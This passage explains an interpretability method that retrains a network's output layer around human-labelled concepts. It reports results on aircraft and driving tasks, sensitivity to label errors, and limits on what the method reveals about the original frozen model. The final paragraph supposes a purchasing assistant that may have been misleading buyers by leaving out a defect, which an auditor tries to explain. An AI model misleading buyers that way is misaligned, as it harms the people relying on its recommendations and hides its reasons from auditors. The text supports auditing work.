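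Most of the improvement came from the new design, which gives an absent concept a vector of length near zero, so the concept contributes almost nothing. Training for the three properties added 6.4 points on the aircraft task and 2.3 on driving, though the driving gain is well within the uncertainty. The method also depends heavily on correct labels. In a separate aircraft test, making 10 per cent of the labels wrong cut the share from 97.3 to 71.6 per cent but barely changed the accuracy of the concepts.

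These percentages describe the new network, not the original, frozen one. The original's output layer is not used, and its replacement learns to give similar answers using concepts that people chose. In the driving task, the replacement matched the intended steering, throttle and brake less closely than the earlier method did. The original network may have flown the aircraft by tracking something that no label mentions, so even a share of 100 per cent would not show which concepts it used.

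The training can greatly change the computation when either of two concepts is sufficient on its own. If A alone gives 1, B alone gives 1 and both together give 1, their separate contributions add up to 2, which violates independence. The training would push the network towards another arrangement, such as one where each concept contributes half. Testing one concept at a time would then find both, because the network would no longer use the computation that hid them.

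A company could build its next purchasing assistant like this and get a more reliable list of reasons for each recommendation, if someone had thought to label "misleading the buyer" in the training data. The auditor, however, is examining an existing model. If she added such layers to it, she would learn which concepts the new layers use, but not why the original model left out the defect.
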